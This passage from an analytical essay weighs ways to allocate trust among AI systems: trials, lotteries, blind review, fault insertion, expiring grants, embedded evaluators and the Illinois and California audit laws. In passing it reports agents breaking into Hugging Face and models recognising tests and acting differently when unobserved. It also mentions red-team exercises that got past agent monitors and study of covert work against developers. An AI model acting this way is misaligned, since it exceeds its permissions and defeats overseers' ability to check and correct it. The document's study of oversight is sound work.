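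Supervision can limit the harm B might do during the trial. The company could require a person to approve B's irreversible actions, or run B alongside A without letting B's decisions take effect, as Vercel did during its silent run. The trial would then mostly take computing and staff time. The company would still learn little about failures that happen once in 1,000 tasks, and B might behave differently once its decisions took effect.

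Other companies would benefit from knowing how B performed, but the company that runs the trial bears the whole cost, so companies will probably run too few trials. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais studied the same problem among workers. She hired 952 randomly chosen people in an online marketplace and published evaluations of their work. Being hired improved workers' later employment, and so did getting a more detailed evaluation. Under assumptions she considered plausible, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment. A group of buyers or a government could likewise pay for trials of new AI systems and publish the results.

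### Drawing lots

When two estimates are almost equal, choosing the higher one means a trivial difference determines which system builds a record. Under one way of grouping system B, for example, the company's quality estimates were 79.5 for A and 79.2 for B. An allocator could instead reject every candidate below its threshold for the role and draw lots among the rest, so that neither fame nor an earlier lucky win would affect the draw.

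Some research funders already do this, partly because experts struggle to rank good proposals. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement about their quality. All the applications were fairly strong, so the result does not show that reviewers would miss a bad one.

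Small differences in ranking can have lasting effects. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch researchers whose scores fell just above or just below the line for an early grant. Over the next eight years, the winners accumulated more than twice as much funding as the losers, partly because the losers applied for less.

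Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded one type of grant by lottery, after a panel removes unsuitable proposals. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants and found that 63% favoured this and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported lotteries for other types of grant. There is little evidence yet on whether lotteries lead to better research.

A lottery lowers the chance of appointing a reliable system when the allocator's prior contains real information. After the easy test, A was 90.3% likely to be reliable and B 70.6%, so a fair draw between them would lower that chance from 90.3% to about 80.5%. A single draw can also leave later trust to chance, because only the winner goes on to build a record. In the urn model, the system that wins the first role has a 75% chance of ending ahead, however it won. Assigning each task at random avoids this problem.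 It also lets the company compare the two systems' results directly, since neither gets systematically easier work.

### Hiding who made the system

Blind assessment keeps names from influencing the scores, just as lotteries keep them from influencing the choice. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin gave papers submitted to a computer science conference to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors and by 2.10 for papers from top companies.

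Removing a model's name may not disguise it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models' habits were still detectable after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text. A person would probably do much worse, but Ansari and colleagues found that AI judges can favour their own answers even with the names removed. Hiding a system's identity should matter less when assessors score what it did, such as whether it approved a forbidden code change, than when they score its prose.

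Hiding a system's lineage also hides useful information about a new model with no record of its own. An allocator can keep that information by having assessors score the work blind, then combining their score with a prior based on the developer's record, using a weight it wrote down beforehand. A good reputation would then count once, in the prior, instead of also inflating the score.

Some evaluators hide the test from the developer instead, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs its AILuminate benchmark privately and keeps reserve prompts so that it can rotate them. It also describes an evaluation of a Google model in which Google could not see the prompts. However, a model could still recognise hidden prompts as a test.

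### Checking trusted and untrusted systems equally

If staff check less of a trusted system's work, they will see fewer of its failures. A company can correct for this by comparing all its systems on random samples of work of the same size. It would still do whatever additional checks it needs to prevent harm, and a new system may need many more of these than a trusted one.

The samples have to be large. Suppose system A fails on 2% of tasks, system B fails on 1%, and staff check 500 tasks from each. Even if the staff catch every failure in the sample, A, the worse system, has about a 7% chance of appearing to fail less often. Increasing the samples to 2,000 tasks each would cut this to under 1% but take four times as much work.

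Checkers can also become less careful with a system they trust. To measure this, a company can insert known faults into the material they check and count how many they find. Software engineers have used the method since the 1970s to estimate how many real faults remain:

estimated real faults = real faults found × known faults inserted / known faults found

Suppose staff find six real faults in each system's sample. They also find 18 of the 20 known faults inserted into B's sample, but only nine of the 20 inserted into A's. The estimated totals are 6 × 20 / 18 = 6.7 real faults for B and 6 × 20 / 9 = 13.3 for A, twice as many, although staff found the same number in both. These estimates are rough because so few faults were inserted. For A's sample, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 23% to 68%.

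The formula assumes that inserted faults are as hard to notice as real ones. If they are easier to notice, it will overstate how well people check. The company also has to remove the inserted faults before they do damage, and checkers who learn to recognise them may stop looking for anything else. Despite these difficulties, airports use software that adds images of imaginary weapons to X-ray scans to measure how many the screeners miss.

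Regular practice at finding faults may also keep people alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short periods of searching with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more targets in later searches where targets were rare.

Developers have also invited outsiders to test the automated systems that monitor their AI agents. METR lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 and another at OpenAI, published in October, in which its staff tried to get past these monitors. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which shows that the monitors can miss things but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

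### Trust that expires

Authority usually lasts until somebody removes it, so a system can keep a role long after the evidence for giving it that role is out of date. An allocator can grant trust for one kind of task and a fixed period, and require new evidence for renewal. The grant could also end when the developer changes the model or the company widens the role. Anthropic did something somewhat similar when it listed developments that would call its February sabotage report into doubt.

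Earlier, a company that stood to gain 1 from a reliable system and lose 19 from an unreliable one needed to be 95% sure before granting a role. Suppose the role lasts a year and both amounts build up evenly. Splitting the year into quarters does not help by itself, because it shrinks the gain and the loss from each grant in the same proportion. Renewal helps if it removes bad systems. Suppose the first renewal check catches 80% of unreliable systems, the other 20% pass every check, and reliable systems always pass. The expected loss from an unreliable system is then:

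4.75 + 0.2 × 14.25 = 7.6

The threshold falls from 95% to 7.6 / 8.6, or 88.4%. System A, at 90.3%, would now qualify for a first quarter, though not for a full year without review.

This benefit disappears if renewal becomes a formality. An incumbent's clean record is weak evidence if people hardly checked its work, so the renewal test should use evidence gathered since the last grant, with the incumbent and any alternatives checked equally. Expiry also doesn't prevent a catastrophe on the first day of a grant.

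The American Board of Internal Medicine certified doctors for life until 1990, when it began issuing certificates that expire. John Hayes and colleagues (2014) compared doctors with the two kinds of certificate at four veterans' hospitals and found no significant difference on ten measures of care quality. The doctors with lifetime certificates were older and more experienced, which could have hidden a benefit from renewal, but the result doesn't support the idea that an expiry date is enough to improve performance.

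### Independent evaluators

A company can use any of these remedies by itself, but it cannot inspect a developer's training data or internal incidents. For those it has to rely on the developer, which has a product to sell. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the result to what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so a developer that spends more on safety cannot charge more for it. Publishing more information may not help, because a developer that documents its system's weaknesses gives critics and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that stays silent avoids this.

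One proposal is independent certification based on what happens when people use a system, rather than on the developer's procedures or benchmark scores. This evidence would be harder for a model to manipulate by recognising a test. But new systems don't have it yet, so a certificate that required a long record would go first to systems that already hold roles. That could strengthen their lead, unless newcomers could build a record through supervised trials.

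In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

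Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started receiving this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. These are better terms than METR had for its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, when the company could block publication altogether.

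OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects others:

| Evaluator | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risk assessment by six staff | no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
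| SecureBio at Anthropic | review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August Risk Report | needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six staff spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developer | cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | narrower than METR's own proposal |
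| Transluce at OpenAI | six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests | cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | monitoring and debugging of training runs | mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

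Money can also compromise independence. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI, but Anthropic is funding the work of one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend much on Anthropic, but it still has an interest in keeping the partnership.

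Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's cooperation. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the exercise. For example, it gave companies the option of a silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

When an evaluation ends without a published verdict, the missing review can be informative. Suppose an evaluator would give an unfavourable verdict on 70% of unreliable systems and 10% of reliable ones, and developers suppress every unfavourable verdict. A favourable verdict is still three times as likely for a reliable system (0.9 / 0.3). Silence is seven times as likely for an unreliable one (0.7 / 0.1), but a buyer can learn from it only if they know a review took place. It therefore helps to announce evaluations publicly before there are any results. If evaluators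 soften their verdicts to keep their access, favourable verdicts also become less informative.

Independence also does not make a weak test stronger, because an outsider who repeats a saturated test will get the same scores. The advantage of embedded evaluators is that they can use evidence that outside tests miss, such as training records and transcripts of a model's internal use.

People may not be able to read all of that evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. An evaluator that is independent of a developer can therefore still depend on AI systems, perhaps including models that make the same mistakes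 as the one under review.

### Two state laws

The embedded evaluations are voluntary. Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

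Auditors will check whether a developer complies with the safety framework the law requires it to write. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* adds that this framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. That is relevant to high-trust roles such as automated research. But a developer could comply with an undemanding framework, and compliance does not show that its model would behave acceptably in the role a particular customer gives it.

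Industry groups objected to the audits. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called them an expensive requirement in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), although the revenue threshold exempts small firms. TechNet, a technology trade group, had a better objection. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet was concerned that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Two auditors could then reach different verdicts on the same developer, which would give developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

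California has regulated the auditors instead, through Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors who assess AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they may not review their own earlier work or accept an audit if a financial or other interest would probably impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the company within the previous 12 months. The state will also give a special credential to some organisations that apply. Developers do not have to obtain an audit, but having one can help reduce their legal liability.

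### Whether a certificate becomes one more credential

A certificate is better evidence than a famous name only if unreliable systems would often fail to get it. Illinois's annual audits may not meet this condition. If every large developer passes, a pass will not help a buyer choose among them. A buyer might also distrust a small developer for having no audit, although the law never required one. In California, reduced liability gives every developer, including those with unreliable systems, an extra reason to seek an audit. In Spence's terms, this larger reward requires a signal that is harder to fake.

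Developers already value outside assessment partly for its effect on their reputation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust in its evaluations and safeguards among its aims. This motive need not make the assessments misleading. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, says that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

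More detail would make certificates harder to misread. A certificate could name the version and role it covers, give an expiry date, and state how many deliberately faulty systems had passed the same assessment. MINT Research describes a proposal by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute for four levels of assurance, which would avoid a single pass mark for very different roles. Evaluators can also publish the limits of their own work. Transluce, for example, plans to report which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. Buyers would still have to read these details, and a busy buyer may check only that a certificate exists.

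### Reasons to leave the leader in place

All these remedies have drawbacks, and the trusted system may be the best. If B had only a 10% chance of being the better system in the earlier example, the company would expect it to succeed on 63.5% of tasks. A 50-task trial would then lose 8.25 successes on average and gain an average of 0.015 successes per later task, so the company would need 550 more tasks to make up the loss. Developers replace their models so often that both systems might be obsolete by then.

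Trials also expose people to systems that the company expects to be worse. In medicine, researchers generally consider it acceptable to randomly assign patients to treatments only when experts are uncertain which is better. A company that thinks B is probably worse does not meet that standard, and the customers who suffer from B's mistakes may not be the ones who benefit from what the company learns. This objection is much weaker if supervisors catch the mistakes, but people caught very few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

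Using several systems brings its own risks. Suppose systems A and B each have an independent 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that an attacker could exploit. A company that uses both has a 9.75% chance of being exposed to at least one flaw, compared with 5% if it uses only A. Because the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%, using both helps when the company could move work from a flawed system to the other one. It is harmful when a single breach anywhere would be disastrous.

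The protection is also weaker if the systems share flaws. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this with 27 versions of a program that programmers had written independently from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. AI models that learn from similar data may also fail together, and Goel and colleagues found that capable models make overlapping mistakes. A company that adds a second system for safety could then have to maintain two sets of instructions, permissions and checks for little extra protection.
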